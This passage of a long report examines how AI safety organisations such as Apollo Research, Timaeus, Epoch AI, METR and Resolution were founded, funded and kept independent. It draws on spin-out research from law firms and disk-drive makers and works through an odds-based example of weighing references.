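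Of the eight starting members Apollo listed, Beren Millidge had already left on good terms and Jérémy Scheurer was due to join in a few months. The two known MATS fellows, Hobbhahn and Mikita Balesni, were therefore a third of the six people at launch, so Apollo passes the one-quarter test for a cohort spin-out a little more comfortably than if all eight are counted. Apollo called its starting team unusually large and expected it to work because many of the members had worked together before. The team also had a chief operating officer, Chris Akin, from the start. Hobbhahn had worried that operations would hold Apollo back, but by September he no longer did.

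Apollo launched with Rethink Priorities as its host and enough money to start, but it paid less than competitive salaries and estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year. In June Open Philanthropy gave it a start-up grant of $1,535,480. If this was in addition to the money Apollo already had, it closed the gap within about a month of the launch. Apollo had said it would hire once it had closed the gap, and Hobbhahn posted a job notice on 4 August.

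By the end of the year, Apollo was working from a shared office in Whitechapel, east London, where a Prospect reporter visited Hobbhahn, then 27, for the article *Can we make AI safe*. Apollo had also begun working with the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce.

Hobbhahn credits MATS with Apollo's existence, but he already had funding, co-authors and a part-time job in the field before the cohort began. By his account, the fellowship's contribution was mutual trust. Another programme that put the same people in one building might have worked as well, but few such programmes existed in early 2023.

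### Timaeus

Hoogland stayed on for MATS's extension. He became interested in how AI systems develop as they learn and helped organize two conferences on the subject, one on singular learning theory and alignment and the other on developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's internal structure changes during training. Timaeus's research agenda grew out of these conferences.

MATS later asked its alumni what the fellowship had changed. One published answer says that two conferences on singular learning theory probably would not have happened in any form without it. The answer about Timaeus itself is more cautious, and MATS quotes it as beginning "Very hard to say". Hoogland thought something like the research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later. This claim is weaker than Hobbhahn's and perhaps more typical, since most good research ideas have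 more than one person close to developing them.

Timaeus did more of its work in public before launching than Apollo did. Its researchers released a paper on measuring the complexity of neural networks in August 2023, then held a retreat in Amsterdam and a hackathon in Melbourne. *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced the organization on 22 October, nearly five months after Apollo's launch. By then a funder could read the paper and talk to people who had attended the events.

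Timaeus had no main office at first. Its members met in online seminars and on a public chat server, and they held regular workshops in person. This suited a field whose specialists lived far apart.

A month before the announcement, Hobbhahn wrote that he would give Hoogland's work at least $500,000 for a year if he had the money. Open Philanthropy eventually recommended two grants to Timaeus totaling $1,557,000, almost the same as Apollo's start-up grant. In a later hiring round, for jobs starting in April 2025, Timaeus offered $70,000 to $140,000 a year. Timaeus was still remote then but expected to settle in Berkeley or London within six months. Four of its people helped found Resolution in 2026.

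Whether Timaeus is a spin-out of MATS depends on whose project one thinks it was. Of the three people who announced it, only Hoogland has a documented place in the cohort, so Timaeus doesn't qualify by headcount. Its research agenda began during his fellowship, but MATS never ran the agenda as its own project. "Cohort link" still seems the right description.

### Decode Research and Cadenza Labs

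A fellow can also join an existing project. Johnny Lin, who had earlier founded a privacy company, ran Neuronpedia, a website that began as a game in which players tried to explain what individual neurons in a language model respond to. According to Neuronpedia, players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

The game served only one narrow research question. In early 2024, under Joseph Bloom's direction, Neuronpedia dropped the game and became a platform where researchers who study the inside of models can browse and share results. The LTFF funded the platform for one year. According to Neuronpedia's announcement, Lin worked on it full-time while Bloom helped with research direction and product management. Bloom, Lin and Curt Tigges then worked together as Decode Research. By January 2025, Decode had a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro (Neuronpedia, *Privacy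 Policy & Terms of Use*, 2025).

MATS says that one scholar from its spring 2024 extension (probably Bloom) co-founded Decode. Decode is a success for the fellowship but not a spin-out of it, since Lin and his website came from elsewhere. Its founders had a working product, users and a year's funding before they needed an organization, which is a good order for a fellow to copy.

Cadenza Labs had a harder start. It began during the same winter programme as Apollo and Timaeus, and worked on how to extract a model's knowledge from its internal states. Hobbhahn named its research lead, along with Hoogland, as someone whose work deserved $500,000 or more, but in September 2023 Cadenza was still looking for money to continue.

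Groups that give up at this stage are hard to trace, because they have no charity to dissolve and little reason to announce that they have stopped. Lists of organizations founded by alumni therefore leave out most of the failures. Some would-be founders find something they prefer. An experienced machine-learning engineer commented on Hobbhahn's essay that he would love to start an organization, and he invited others to join him. He had spent about a year and a half on independent research while many safety teams rejected him. He later added that the comment had led to a good job.

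When MATS asked scholars at the end of the spring 2024 extension about their plans, almost all hoped to join an existing safety organization. A few who were considering founding one worried about getting steady funding and competing with richer groups. A funder should ask a team from a cohort whether its members would still start the organization if each had a job offer from an established one.

### How many fellows become founders

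MATS has described the same figure in two ways. In his appeal to donors, Kidd wrote that 10 percent of alumni from before 2025 "founded AI safety orgs or teams". In an advertisement for its ninth programme, MATS said that 10 percent had co-founded active AI safety or security start-ups, and named Apollo, Timaeus, Atla AI, Leap Labs, Theorem Labs and Workshop Labs. Someone who sets up a new team inside an existing company fits the first description but not the second.

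Both versions count people rather than organizations. The number of organizations depends on how many alumni helped found each one, not on the size of the founding team. Decode, for example, had three people, but only one came from the extension. If there were 400 alumni, an invented number, ten percent would be 40 founders. They would have founded about 13 organizations if each had three alumni founders, or 40 if each had one, like Decode.

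The real numbers are probably smaller. Kidd counts 446 alumni in total and says that MATS supports 100 fellows twice a year. If about 200 of them finished in 2025, then roughly 250 finished earlier, and 10 percent of those is 25 people, who could account for 8 to 25 organizations.

Individual cohorts give lower rates. One of the 36 scholars in the spring 2024 extension, or just under 3 percent, had co-founded an organization when MATS followed up about five months later. Only 18 people responded, so MATS may have missed someone. One founder is less than 2 percent of the 63 scholars MATS reports for the main programme before the extension. The winter 2022–23 cohort produced the two organizations that MATS mentions most often, and counting one founder each for Apollo, Timaeus and Cadenza gives 3 of 58, or about 5 percent.

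Some of the difference is because five months is too short for most people to find co-founders and a grant. Timaeus took longer than that. Other members of the early cohorts may also have founded less well-known companies. Still, about five more of the 63 scholars would have to become founders for the group to reach 10 percent.

Self-selection also weakens the survey data behind such figures. MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and received 123 replies. According to an unsigned analysis of the survey, alumni chose whether to answer, and those who did were mostly engaged and successful. Founders are easy to find without a survey, so this bias probably distorts the founder count less than it distorts claims about what MATS caused.

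Several programmes can also claim the same founder. Of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 139 (21.5 percent) had attended at least one other fellowship, and the share was about the same for MATS alone. If founders are as likely as other fellows to have attended more than one, adding up the programmes' reported totals would count about one founder in five more than once. The 647 profiles cover fellowships and later careers, so a researcher could use them to count founders the same way for all nine programmes. That would be a better check on the 10 percent figure than another survey.

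The founder rate affects what each new organization costs a funder. Kidd puts the cost of one additional fellow at $40,800. If 10 percent of fellows became founders, MATS would spend $408,000 on fellowships per founder, or about $1.2 million for an organization with three alumni founders. If one in 63 did, it would spend about $2.6 million per founder. These sums count only founders, which is unfair to a programme that mainly trains researchers, and Kidd says that 80 percent of the pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety. But a research fellowship may be an expensive way to get new organizations if a funder doesn't also value the researchers.

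These figures don't show how many of the founders would have started an organization without the fellowship. Fellowships already score their applicants, so they could follow those who narrowly missed a place and count how many founded organizations. MATS could do this with its past applications, without changing how it selects fellows.

### The Founding and Field-Building track

Some fellows founded organizations after MATS's research training, but MATS had no track for founders until 2026. Its Founding and Field-Building track now accepts people who want to start an organization or run programmes that help the field grow. The first cohort started on 28 September 2026 and finishes on 4 December, so it has no results yet. According to MATS, fellows on all tracks get $5,000 a month, a computing budget of $8,000 a month, housing, meals and travel. Those on the founding track may then get an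 extension of 6 to 12 months, much longer than the 2024 extension.

Mentors include founders and chief executives, and the work MATS describes varies considerably between them. One mentor wants fellows to spend the first week or two deciding what to do and the rest of the time doing it, with at least two half-hour meetings a week. A group of mentors who have sold their own company will help fellows build companies that supply tools for checking AI systems. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit concerned with AI welfare, mainly wants capable people to run events and expand its work.

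Halcyon Futures, which backs new AI safety organizations, has three mentors on the track, including its founder, Mike McCormick. It expects fellows to build something, but it doesn't expect a polished pitch. It also wants some fellows to search its database of thousands of contacts for people who might suit the companies it funds. That work is useful, but it's closer to a job at Halcyon than to founding an organization.

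Having an investor as a mentor helps a cohort get its first grant sooner. It can also hurt a team that Halcyon decides not to fund, because other funders may take the decision as a judgement by the people who knew the team best. A mentor can reduce the harm by writing down the reason for the decision, which may simply be that the project doesn't suit Halcyon.

The track also has less time to test people than its fellows might think. A research fellow can show a funder a paper that others can check. After ten weeks, a founder may have only a prototype, a few interested users or a plan, and will have to gather the rest of the evidence during the extension. Because the track combines founding with other work, MATS should count separately how many fellows arrived intending to found an organization, and how many of those organizations still exist 18 months later.

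### The dispute over larger cohorts

In November 2025 Kidd argued that AI safety needs many more founders, and that the field gives researchers too much of the available status and money. He said he didn't really understand the worry that fast growth lowers quality. He wrote that funders and advanced programmes can keep their standards high if weaker candidates arrive, and that most of the world's talented people are outside AI safety.

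Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He also wants more organizations, but he thinks the best ones came from people who had written a lot and developed their own understanding of the problem. If programmes simply encourage young people to found something in AI safety, he expects many to build practice tasks for training AI models and sell the tasks to frontier labs. He guesses this would make matters worse.

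He also rejected the idea that high standards solve the problem. He argued that some of the people a growing field attracts and then turns away learn to imitate whatever the selectors look for, and others press the selectors to lower the bar, which makes every measure of talent less reliable. Kidd replied that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years, and that he didn't feel much pressure from rejected applicants.

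This surprised Habryka, who thought the typical participant had obviously become worse over the last few cohorts. He claimed that, at the end of a recent programme, half of the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd said this didn't match his experience. He said that MATS had accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025 (about 7 percent of those who completed every stage), and that fellows' coding scores, mentors' ratings and job placements had all improved.

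Habryka answered that his theory predicted a falling acceptance rate, since it means more people are competing to look right to the selectors. He suspected that mentors' ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted people good at machine learning, and MATS had become good at finding them. Kidd agreed that the acceptance rate wasn't counter-evidence on its own. He also partly conceded the change Habryka had noticed. The average fellow now spends much more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier, and few fellows had taken part in MATS's strategy workshops. Kidd thinks the shift towards experiments is good.

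Kidd and Habryka were largely talking about different qualities. Kidd's evidence shows fairly well that technical skill has improved. Habryka was talking about strategic judgement, and he offered only his impressions of the people he had met. Another commenter asked how anyone could identify good strategic thinking. Without an agreed measure, neither MATS nor its critics can show whether it still selects for judgement.

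The quality of the typical fellow may be a poor guide to how well a cohort produces founders. A cohort of 100 needs only two or three good founders, so its best members could improve while the typical one gets worse. A larger cohort also gives each founder more possible partners. But larger cohorts could produce fewer founders if selection by coding tests turns away the unusual applicants who would have founded something. The winter 2022–23 cohort had only 58 fellows and produced both Apollo and Timaeus, though later cohorts have had less time to produce organizations.

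Kidd's examples give his case limited support. When Habryka challenged him, Kidd named 16 organizations with successful founders, including METR, GovAI, LawZero and MATS. Apollo is the only one that also appears among the six alumni start-ups in MATS's advertisement. The others mostly support his general claim that founders matter, and provide little evidence about whether fellowships produce founders.

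In response to Habryka's fear about practice tasks, Kidd said he knew of only two such start-ups from the AI safety community, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that he thought promoted safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more such start-ups would appear within one or two years. He also proposed a bet on how well several of the organizations Kidd admires will have turned out after five years, with a small panel of trusted people as judges.

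## What the new organization inherits: people, reputation and funder trust

Kidd and Habryka disagree about which founders do well, and most AI safety organizations are too young for their records to settle the question. Law firms and disk drive makers have much longer histories, and researchers who studied them found that spin-outs are more likely than other new firms to survive, at least early on. This suggests that spin-outs inherit something useful. Inheritance here means whatever passes from parent to spin-out, including people, know-how, working habits, reputation, contacts and funders' confidence, and some of it can do harm.

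### Spin-outs in other industries

In *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, Phillips (2002) used an annual legal directory to trace 513 Silicon Valley law partnerships between 1946 and 1996. In 137 of them, at least one founder had worked at another local firm within the previous three years. He compared these spin-outs with partnerships whose founders had no such local experience, though some had probably practised elsewhere. He counted a firm as a failure when it disappeared from the directory or shrank to a single lawyer.

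In their first six years, the spin-outs failed at a rate 38 percent lower than the comparison firms (coefficient −0.48, standard error 0.18; e^−0.48 ≈ 0.62). The margin of error is wide, from about 12 to 57 percent lower. Around 8 percent of all the firms failed in a typical year, so roughly 61 of 100 ordinary new firms would last six years, compared with 74 of 100 spin-outs. After the sixth year there was no clear difference, as one would expect if an inheritance gives only a head start.

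*Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) studied disk-drive makers from 1977 to 1997. Of the 153 firms that entered the industry in that period, 40 were spin-outs. These were more likely than other start-ups to survive from one year to the next (coefficient 0.70, standard error 0.31). The usual readings of such a coefficient imply that spin-outs failed at about half the rate of other start-ups. With only 40 spin-outs, the true reduction in failure rate could be as small as a tenth or as large as three-quarters.

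Phillips had assumed that know-how passes from parent to spin-out, and Agarwal and colleagues tested this. They scored each firm from 0 to 1 by how close its drives came to the most advanced ones on sale. The industry average was 0.44, and spin-outs scored 0.14 higher than other start-ups. A parent's score in the year before the separation also predicted its spin-out's later scores, but only weakly. If one parent scored 0.4 higher than another, its spin-out scored only about 0.06 higher. Spin-outs more clearly inherited their parents' habit of getting to market early. A third of the spin-outs whose parents had been among the first to sell a new size of drive did the same, compared with 7 percent of the other spin-outs.

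Existing drive makers backed some new firms, for example as subsidiaries or joint ventures. These firms had technology about as good as the spin-outs', but they were no more likely to survive than ordinary start-ups. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the parent's involvement held these firms back, though they warn that the group included several kinds of venture.

Chatterji (2009), in *Spawned with a silver spoon?*, studied a third industry, medical devices, and found that companies started by former employees of established firms performed better than other new entrants.

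### Whether the parent or the founders deserve the credit

These results don't prove that the parent firms helped. Able people tend to get jobs at good firms, and they would probably have founded good firms anyway. Spin-outs would then do better even if their founders learned nothing from their old employers.

Phillips partly addressed this problem by adjusting for the founders' ages, the size of the firm, the range of law it practised and the state of the market. The spin-outs' founders were on average slightly younger than other founders, so general experience doesn't explain their advantage. But he had no measure of the founders' ability, such as grades or earlier results in court.

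Phillips found that among founders who had been junior or middle-ranking lawyers, those from a parent firm twice as large had a failure rate about a third lower. Founders who had been name partners, the senior lawyers a firm is named after, did not benefit from a larger parent and may have been harmed by it. Ability alone does not easily explain this difference, since if large firms simply hired abler people, their name partners should have done well too. Phillips thought it unlikely that large firms had pushed out their weaker name partners, because firms usually give such people an honorary title and keep the name.

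The disk-drive study measured the parent's know-how before the spin-out existed, so the spin-out can't have caused it. However, the best engineers may have chosen to work for the most advanced firms. Agarwal and colleagues had little information about individual founders, so they could not separate what founders had learned from the ability they already had. Chatterji compared former employees with other entrants, so the better performance he found may also reflect the founders' existing ability. A stronger test would follow people who founded organizations both with and without an experienced parent, but AI safety has too few of them.

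A funder choosing between teams may not need to know whether good parent organizations train people well or merely select good people, because a team's parent is informative either way. Someone deciding whether to keep a team inside a host for another year does need to know, because if the host merely selects good people, the team would learn nothing from the extra year.

### Why charities may be different

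A law firm closes when clients stop paying, but a charity that does poor research can survive for as long as a funder likes it. Agarwal and colleagues concede that survival is an imperfect measure even for companies, since some weak firms survive and some sound ones close by choice. Timaeus merged into Resolution less than three years after it launched. A merger like this would probably count as a failure in the law-firm data, but it gave Timaeus's researchers far more money and colleagues.

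Funder trust can also produce the longer survival that the studies attribute to know-how. If grantmakers prefer teams from parent organizations they know, those teams will last longer even if they are no better than others. Funders who then treat survival as evidence of quality are partly measuring the effect of their own grants.

Phillips expected his findings to apply less well when a spin-out is a different kind of organization from its parent, as when a manager leaves a manufacturer to start a consultancy. METR fits his framework fairly well because it left ARC, a nonprofit, to do the same work as another nonprofit. AVERI is closer to the consultancy example because its founder left an AI company to write standards for auditing such companies.

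These studies would also be difficult to repeat in AI safety. Nearly every founder has worked somewhere else in the field, so there is hardly anyone to compare the spin-outs with. For now, it seems reasonable to expect a good parent organization to give a spin-out a modest head start, and to look closely at what each team brings with it.

### People: shared experience and tacit skill

People who have worked together know who is careful, who is fast and who will object to a weak argument. Phillips argues that the founders of a spin-out also don't have to invent a pay system, a division of labour or a way of settling disputes, because they can start with the parent organization's. A group of strangers has to work all this out while doing the research.

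Some of what they know is tacit, meaning that people learn it on the job and can't fully write it down. When an AI model fails a test, for example, someone has to judge whether the task was too hard or the test was broken. A written protocol helps, but people get better at this by looking at many failures with a more experienced colleague.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that founders transfer such knowledge better than people hired later. A founder sees the whole organization and benefits when everyone in it learns what the founder knows. A later hire may understand only one department and may prefer to remain the only person who can do a particular task. Agarwal and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the spin-outs' better scores, but they did not compare founders with hires directly. If they are right, the first few people to move matter more than those who follow. A funder therefore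 has reason to check that the founders did the work it admires, especially when only part of a team is leaving.

Staff who stay at the parent can still help a spin-out. *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal* (Hoetker and Agarwal, 2007) examined what happened to disk-drive makers' knowledge after the firms left the industry. It found that being able to consult the original firm as a working example was critical to copying its knowledge successfully. The study was about firms in general rather than spin-outs, but the lesson probably carries over. Sentient Futures can still ask Hive's staff how they do things, whereas GovAI can't ask the Future of Humanity Institute, which has closed. A team whose parent may close should record how the parent does its routine work while there are still people to ask.

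### People: missing skills and bad habits

A research team inside a larger organization often has little practice in running an organization. The host does the payroll, its lawyers read the contracts, and someone more senior dismisses people. The law-firm study offers some evidence on how much this matters, because it compares spin-outs with each other. The comparison covers the study's 137 spin-outs, 74 of which failed, and the table converts the coefficients into multiples of the failure rate.

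| The spin-out's background | Compared with | Failure rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A founder had been a name partner | Founders had been associates | 0.44 times | 0.21 to 0.93 |
| A founder had been an ordinary partner | Founders had been associates | 0.54 times | 0.28 to 1.05 |
| A parent had failed in the three years before | No parent had failed | 2.3 times | 1.3 to 4.3 |
| Two or more parents | One parent | 2.4 times | 0.9 to 6.8 |

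Associates are junior lawyers who do research and draft documents under supervision, and most never see how the partners run the firm. Phillips cites evidence that performance as an associate is a poor predictor of performance as a partner. Firms founded by former partners did better, perhaps because the partners had brought in clients and managed people, although the partners may also have been more capable.

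A team lead who has hired staff and defended a budget is more like a partner, and most research fellows are more like associates. Founders can recruit someone with the experience they lack, as Apollo did by starting with a chief operating officer. Among founders of the disk-drive spin-outs, 72 percent came from research or production, and the rest came from marketing or finance. A funder could ask which members of a founding team have managed a budget, dismissed someone or told a board about a serious mistake.

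Bad habits are harder to spot because they feel normal to the people who have them. Phillips concludes that founders may carry over a parent's ways of working whether or not these are useful. Name partners gained nothing from a large parent, he argues, because they had helped create its procedures and were attached to them. Someone who has run a large group at a frontier lab may be used to plentiful computing power, a recruiting department and colleagues who handle legal questions. A former official may require more approvals for a purchase than it needs.

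The finding about failed parents may not apply when a lab closes a safety team, because the lab itself hasn't failed. OpenAI broke up Brundage's team while the company was thriving, so a funder can't judge from the closure how well the team worked. If a team had missed its deadlines for years or lost most of its staff, the funder would have more reason to worry and would want to know what the founders plan to do differently.

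Resolution is the obvious example of an organization with multiple parents. Phillips suggests that such firms struggle because their founders have to reconcile different ways of working, but his evidence is thin. Only 19 firms had more than one parent, and the range in the table includes no effect. Resolution's separate divisions let each group keep many of its own habits, which should reduce friction at first, but the groups will still have to agree on matters such as pay and what to publish.

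Lahiri, Pahnke and colleagues (2019) studied innovation teams at medical-device ventures between 1986 and 2007 and found that putting star inventors on the same team as inventors who had founded the company may limit how well the venture introduces new products. Young companies rely on informal hierarchy, and it can be unclear who should give way when a founder and a star disagree. Research groups don't launch products in the same way, but a safety organization with several famous researchers could have the same trouble. It helps to decide early who has the final say on each project.

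Before they leave, founders can list how the parent hires people, sets pay, reviews research and decides what to publish. Then they can mark the practices they would choose again for an organization of ten people. This takes an afternoon and is easier than changing habits after new staff have learned them.

### Reputation

Researchers who join a spin-out keep the credit for their papers, public forecasts and talks, and for code with a clear record of who wrote it. They also keep their personal contacts, because an official who trusts a particular researcher will probably answer an email that researcher sends from a new address.

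The parent keeps its name and the standing that comes with it. Irving can take his research record from AISI to Resolution, but not the authority of a government institute. A company that would have shown AISI an unreleased model has to decide again whether to show it to Resolution.

A parent organization's name helps founders more when they are less well known. Phillips argues that outsiders know little about junior people, so they learn more from an association with an established firm. This is his other reason for expecting large parents to help junior founders most. OpenAI's name probably added little to Christiano's reputation among alignment researchers by 2021, since they could read his work. A few years at Google DeepMind may persuade a funder to reply to an unknown engineer.

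Agarwal and colleagues describe how investors who can't judge a new technology look for other signs of quality, including a founder's previous employer. This sign is weaker than it looks, because being hired by a famous employer shows only that the employer thought the person could do a particular job. An excellent programmer may be a terrible director. The employer's name also appears on the CVs of people it was glad to see leave.

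Joint work causes the most confusion. If half of a team leaves, both halves can honestly say they produced its best report. Founders should state who designed the study, who ran it and who wrote it up, and ask former colleagues to confirm this. METR mostly avoided this problem because the team left ARC together, but it had to persuade people that work published under ARC's name was METR's own record.

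A new organization can't easily inherit a reputation for independence from a company, and founders from a frontier lab may start out seeming less independent. METR tests products made by OpenAI, where its chief executive used to work. In an earlier post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now bans gifts from lab employees, including gifts made at their direction, according to its *Why donate?*. The stricter rule gives up some potential money, but outsiders can understand and check it much more easily than a limit of one half.

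### Funder trust

Funder trust is a grantmaker's willingness to fund a team based on what it already knows about the people and their earlier work. A grantmaker considering strangers has to find out whether their research is good, whether they spend money as promised and whether they report bad news. If it has funded the team before, it already has reports, budgets and several years of conversations, so it can focus on what the separation changes, such as the new board, the larger budget and the loss of the host's support.

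Epoch AI built up a funder's trust under a host and kept it after the separation. It lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving, worth $47.8 million in total. The first, in June 2022, was for $1.96 million. By April 2024 it had received four, totaling $13.2 million, all while Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor. In April 2025, soon after Epoch became independent, Coefficient Giving gave it $8.5 million, about twice the grant of a year earlier. A grant in October 2026 was for $22.7 million.

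Epoch's move to a different legal entity doesn't seem to have weakened the funder's confidence, though these amounts are only a rough measure of it, because Epoch was growing quickly and would have needed more money anyway, and the grants may cover different lengths of time. Smaller grants also supported specific projects, such as $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres.

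This trust has not spread far to other funders, which suggests that a team that has impressed one funder for years may still have to win over others. The other donations with stated amounts on the list come to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 96 percent of the total. (The total excludes donations below $70,000, a Schmidt Sciences grant with no stated amount, and clients' fees.) Epoch did raise $1.2 million from three other backers in January 2025, around the time it separated, including $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn.

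METR had a parting grant from ARC, but it had to find a new large funder. Its first was the Audacious Project. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious Project raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and RAND to develop and use tests for dangerous AI capabilities. RAND is a long-established American research institute. About $17 million of the money was for METR, enough for roughly two years at its 2024 rate of spending.

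RAND's name may have reassured donors who had never heard of METR, but METR's own test results may have mattered just as much. Since then METR has built a broader base of support than Epoch's. It lists among its donors several foundations, employees of the trading firm Jane Street, and the AI Security Institute. Building that base took longer than relying on one familiar funder, but losing a single donor would probably hurt METR less.

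Resolution's $160 million from Coefficient Giving came much faster and was much larger. The funder already knew part of the team from its grants to Timaeus, but the new grant is around 100 times the total of those grants. The funder could see from Timaeus's record that its people did good research, but could learn little from it about whether anyone at Resolution knew how to spend so much money well.

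Six weeks is very quick for arranging a grant of this size, and trust in the founders was probably one reason. Resolution also says that Coefficient Giving can now work at greater speed and scale, so an unfamiliar team might also have had a faster answer than it would have a few years ago. We can't separate these two causes by looking at one grant. It would be more informative to compare how long Coefficient Giving takes to handle requests for similar amounts from familiar and unfamiliar teams, and the funder has the records to do this.

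It is sensible to make about a third of the money depend on hiring and computing needs, because inherited trust can't guarantee that Resolution will manage to recruit. The condition lets Coefficient Giving check this before it pays for a larger organization. It offers less protection against research that turns out badly, since a group can hire successfully and still pursue the wrong ideas. The base funding also includes a small budget that Resolution can pass on to other researchers and to services the field shares. Those recipients will depend on Resolution's judgement as well as on Coefficient Giving's trust in it.

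Resolution hopes to raise money from other sources after it has shown that AI systems can do part of its theoretical and experimental work. It mentions the OpenAI Foundation and the donations that may follow when Anthropic sells shares to the public. Funders who wait will have results to examine that Coefficient Giving didn't have, but they can't help the organization start.

Founders can help a new funder trust them by letting the parent organization share the team's past budgets, grant reports and reviews. These records should include a project that went badly, because a funder that has seen only successes doesn't know how the team behaves when money or time runs out. That is also when a new organization is most likely to need the funder's patience.

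### How much a reference should change a funder's mind

Suppose a funder thinks that 20 percent of new safety organizations will do work that justifies their cost. It asks someone at the parent organization about a founding team and gets strong praise. To weigh this praise, the funder needs to know how often the referee praises teams that later do badly.

If the referee praises 60 percent of teams that will do well and 20 percent of those that won't, praise is three times as likely for a good team. That 3 is the **likelihood ratio** of the praise. Of 100 teams, 20 are good, and 12 of those get praise. Of the other 80, 16 get praise too. So 12 of the 28 praised teams, or 43 percent, are good.

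The same calculation is shorter with odds. A chance of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. Strong praise multiplies the odds by 3, which gives 3 to 4, or 43 percent. A lukewarm reference should lower the funder's estimate to 11 percent, because only 8 of the 72 teams that don't get strong praise are good.

If a second person at the parent praises the team just as warmly, and the funder treats this as independent evidence, the funder multiplies the odds by 3 again and gets 9 to 4, or 69 percent. That figure is too high if the second referee saw the same project, attended the same meetings and perhaps discussed the team with the first. If the second referee is only repeating the first one's opinion, the probability is still 43 percent.

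Real referees are usually somewhere in between. Suppose the second referee repeats the first half of the time and otherwise makes a fresh judgement that is just as reliable. After one good reference, the second would also be good for 80 percent of the good teams and 60 percent of the others. The second reference therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.33, and it raises the chance that the team is good from 43 to 50 percent. A funder that wanted to be at least 60 percent sure would make the grant if it treated the references as independent, but would keep asking questions if it accounted for the overlap.

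A parent organization may also praise a team generously because it wants to be rid of it. If it would praise 60 percent of good teams and 40 percent of the rest, the ratio falls to 1.5, and one favorable reference raises the estimated chance that the team is good from 20 percent to only 27 percent.

Knowing that an organization is a spin-out should change a funder's estimate less than a good reference would. With the rough survival figures for law firms, spin-outs would make up about 31 percent of the firms that lasted six years and about 20 percent of those that failed. That likelihood ratio of around 1.6 would raise a 20 percent estimate of success to 28 percent. Even this is generous for a charity, because lasting six years is easier than doing work that justifies the cost. The funder also shouldn't add this update in full to a referee's praise, since the referee may be praising skills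 the team learned from the parent.

A better second source would know something the first one doesn't. For METR, this could be an engineer at a company whose model it tested, and for Epoch, a client who used its data to make a decision. A researcher who tried to reproduce the team's results would be better still. Another funder's grant is useful evidence if that funder did its own checks. If that funder gave money mainly because Coefficient Giving had, a third funder should count the two grants as one judgement.

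## Conflicts of interest, rivalry and losses after the separation

A funder may ask a parent organization what it thinks of a new team, and the team may also have to evaluate the parent. METR tests models made by OpenAI, where METR's founder used to work, and readers need to know whether OpenAI could punish METR for an unwelcome result. Separation can also hurt the parent, which loses people it relied on. Sometimes the people who leave do work that their former colleagues think is harmful.

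### A test of independence

An organization can have its own legal entity and still depend on the company it assesses. Four questions help to find such ties:

- Who pays the organization, in money or in kind?
- Who governs it, and could any of those people stop a report?
- What do its staff still own or owe? This includes shares, promises not to criticize a former employer, and the interests of close family.
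- Who controls access to the models or data it needs?

It is best to ask about one company at a time, because an evaluator may be independent of Google but not of OpenAI.

### METR and its critics

Soon after METR took its new name, one critic wrote that it did not qualify as the independent evaluator Anthropic had promised to find, but that no other candidate was better placed. The critic also asked who sat on METR's board. Open Philanthropy had recommended about $1.5 million for METR's parent, ARC, in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, who jointly ran Open Philanthropy at the time and later advised METR, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

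METR has similar ties to OpenAI through its founder, Beth Barnes, and through Paul Christiano, who was advising METR in early 2024 and has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Karnofsky has said that he tells people about the marriage and that his wife has pledged 80 percent of her Anthropic equity to charity, though the pledge isn't legally binding. Telling people lets them discount his advice, but it doesn't change his family's financial stake in Anthropic.

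METR limits its financial conflicts of interest. According to its *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of frontier AI. It also refuses donations from AI companies and their staff, and it doesn't list Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) among its donors. METR and Anthropic still share one funder, Jaan Tallinn. He led Anthropic's first investment round and is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which METR receives money. This connection would matter more if METR had fewer other donors.

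Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for paid evaluation, with larger and older industries as the model. Companies pay the accountants who audit them, for example. But accountants work under professional rules and regulators, and no comparable body yet stops an AI company from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Until one does, METR's policy of working for free seems safer for organizations that can raise enough from donors.

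METR has had its own board since it left ARC, and no AI company can dismiss its director. Its staff are harder to separate from the companies. Barnes has written that METR needs people who might otherwise work at frontier labs, because the labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. Some of these people will have friends at the labs or own shares in them, but an evaluator that refused to hire them might not understand what it was evaluating. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in the relevant report, which is useful because readers are more likely to see them there than in a separate policy.

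Access is METR's weakest point. In an early statement about its role, METR said it had tested models informally with several companies but had no formal arrangements or commitments on access. By 2026, its lawyers were negotiating agreements. Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on a pilot assessment of the risk of losing control of models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Each company received a private report. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could include in its public report but had no editorial control.

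A reader who commented on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) pointed out a footnote about the limits of this arrangement. According to the reader, companies could leave the pilot silently at any time, METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it held back some unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. The silent exit is the worst of these because the public can't distinguish a company that left after reading a bad private report from one that never took part. METR said that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose.

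METR relies on cooperation from AI companies for most of its assessments. It labels 19 of the 22 on its list as partnerships with the company concerned. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

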